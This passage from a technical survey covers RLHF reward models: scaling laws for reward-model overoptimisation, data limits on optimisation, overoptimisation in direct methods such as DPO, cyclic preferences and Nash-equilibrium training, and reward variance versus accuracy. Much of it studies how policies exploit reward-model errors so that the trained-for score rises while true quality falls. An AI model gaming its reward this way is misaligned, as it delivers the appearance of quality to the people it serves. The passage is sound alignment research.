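reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting score at four times the peak's KL divergence. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting score at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

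Estimation error explains much of this pattern. Larger reward models and more preference pairs both raised the gold score. Using four times as many pairs helped substantially, but training four times on the same pairs made no difference. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

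Errors in a reward model don't always lower true quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a higher learned reward always raises the true reward too. With equal variances, each extra unit of learned reward brings half a unit of true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simpler case of a reward model that is wrong by the same constant everywhere, which doesn't change how it ranks responses. True quality falls when the errors favour particular bad responses, as in the table.

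The same pattern can also appear when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of grading criteria, rather than from a reward model fitted to preference pairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports one such run on medical questions. On a harder set of health questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score used for training rose to 72%.

### How much optimisation the data can support

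Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement over the starting policy is at most

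σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy therefore cannot do better than pick the best of roughly 2pM draws. If the draws are normal, their expected maximum grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by 38%. Moving further from the starting policy than a KL divergence of about log(pM) brings no further guaranteed gain and risks overoptimisation. The limit applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, with or without a reward model.

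The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. Returns clearly diminish quickly, but the data barely distinguish between the two logarithmic forms at this size. The experiments tested best-of-N sampling and exponential reweighting of samples, but not policy training or human labels.

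The theory also assumes that rewards are independent, so it leaves out what matters most to the proper-learning hypothesis, a simple rule that connects them. Without such a rule, a verifier cannot generalise from compared responses to new ones. Yet Aouad and colleagues tested their reward models on new prompts, where any improvement has to come from generalisation. The close fit is therefore stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it.

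### Overoptimisation in direct methods

Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using three direct methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with ones written by people. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the largest models did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. IPO and larger models were less prone to the decline.

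Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula, so the results don't favour the logarithmic form in particular. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had no visible relationship to the win rate.

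Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to poor coverage. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses that nobody had compared.

These experiments do not show which route suffers more, because the two studies used different models, tasks and measures of quality. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add the same corrections to both routes, including pessimism about poorly covered responses. They prove that the corrected versions are equivalent when DPO searches only policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the reward class. Pessimism therefore gives neither route an advantage in that setting.

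### Cyclic preferences

Some approximation errors affect every reward model, however large. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward function would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

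The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. With three votes on each pair, each response wins two votes against one rival and one against the other, for a total of three out of six. The maximum-likelihood fit must match each response's total wins, and equal rewards do. The log-likelihood is concave, so no other reward differences fit as well. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance for every pair, although the true chance that the preferred response wins is 67%. More votes in the same proportions would not change this.

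With equal rewards, both reinforcement learning and DPO return the reference policy. If that policy gives A a probability of 80% and B and C 10% each, people would choose C over a response sampled from it about 62% of the time, yet neither method makes C more likely.

The fitted rewards also depend on which pairs people compare. Suppose they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, while their preferences stay the same. The best-fitting rewards are then about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.05, the soft-optimal policy gives A a probability of 93%, although two thirds of people prefer C to A.

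### Pairwise preference models

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose replacing the reward model with a pairwise preference model. It takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that people prefer the first, so it can represent the cycle exactly. Since responses no longer have individual scores to maximise, training looks for the policy with the best win rate against its strongest opponent:

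maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, and it wins at least half the time against any other policy. For the two-to-one cycle, it gives each response a probability of one third. Munos and colleagues show that small changes in the population have little effect on it. In one of their examples, if one group's share falls from 33.3% to 32.3%, the probabilities become 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%. Maximising a fitted reward without a KL penalty would always give the same response.

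*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that both reward-based RLHF and DPO can miss this equilibrium. Its alternative, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), has the policy generate several responses and compares them with each other. The share of comparisons that a response wins becomes its reward for the next training step. This reward changes with the policy, so when A becomes common, C wins more often and gains probability. The policy may keep circling in this way, so the guarantee is for the average of the policies over training. Munos and colleagues avoid averaging by using an algorithm that plays against a mixture of the current and initial policies. Its final policy converges to an equilibrium that includes a KL penalty.

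In tests with three options and cyclic preferences, SPO came close to the exact equilibrium, while training with a reward model usually settled on a single option. But on simulated control tasks with randomly flipped preferences, SPO sometimes did worse than training with a reward model, which can average out the noise. These experiments did not involve language models.

Every reward function defines a pairwise preference model, but not every pairwise model can be derived from a reward function. Using a pairwise model can therefore reduce the approximation error, but may require more data because the model class is larger. It also requires the broader coverage that Huang and colleagues proved necessary for cyclic preferences.

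### Accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a perfectly accurate reward model can still be nearly useless for reinforcement learning. Training also depends on reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own responses differ.

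A reward model can rank responses correctly and still produce a very small gradient. Suppose a policy has two possible responses, and the first has probability p. Raising the first response's logit changes the average reward at a rate of p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 rank the responses just as well as rewards of 1 and 0, but the gradient is a hundred times smaller. Rescaling the rewards would fix this case. Rescaling helps much less if the reward model gives widely different rewards only to responses that the policy almost never writes.

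Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, with other quantities held fixed. Reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but trains the policy quickly, because it scores one good response much higher than all the others.

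The team used a large reward model as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with various reward models, rescaled to the same range. Some of these reward models learned from pairs of the policy's own responses, and others from pairs in an existing dataset. The team also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between the true rewards while keeping their order.

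| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate learned rewards did. During the first couple of passes, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true quality, while accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to have high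 accuracy and low variance.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With learned reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall, and more accurate reward models generally reached the same quality at a lower KL divergence. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found that accuracy on human preferences best predicts the outcome of RLHF. The two findings are compatible because the importance of accuracy depends on the reward models being compared and the length of training.

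Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for another. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model varied from policy to policy. Training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true quality.

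Methods that use only the order of the scores are not affected by low variance. For best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small the differences between its scores. The online DPO that Swamy and colleagues used for summaries keeps only the highest- and lowest-ranked samples, so compressing the reward model's scores would not have changed the training pairs.
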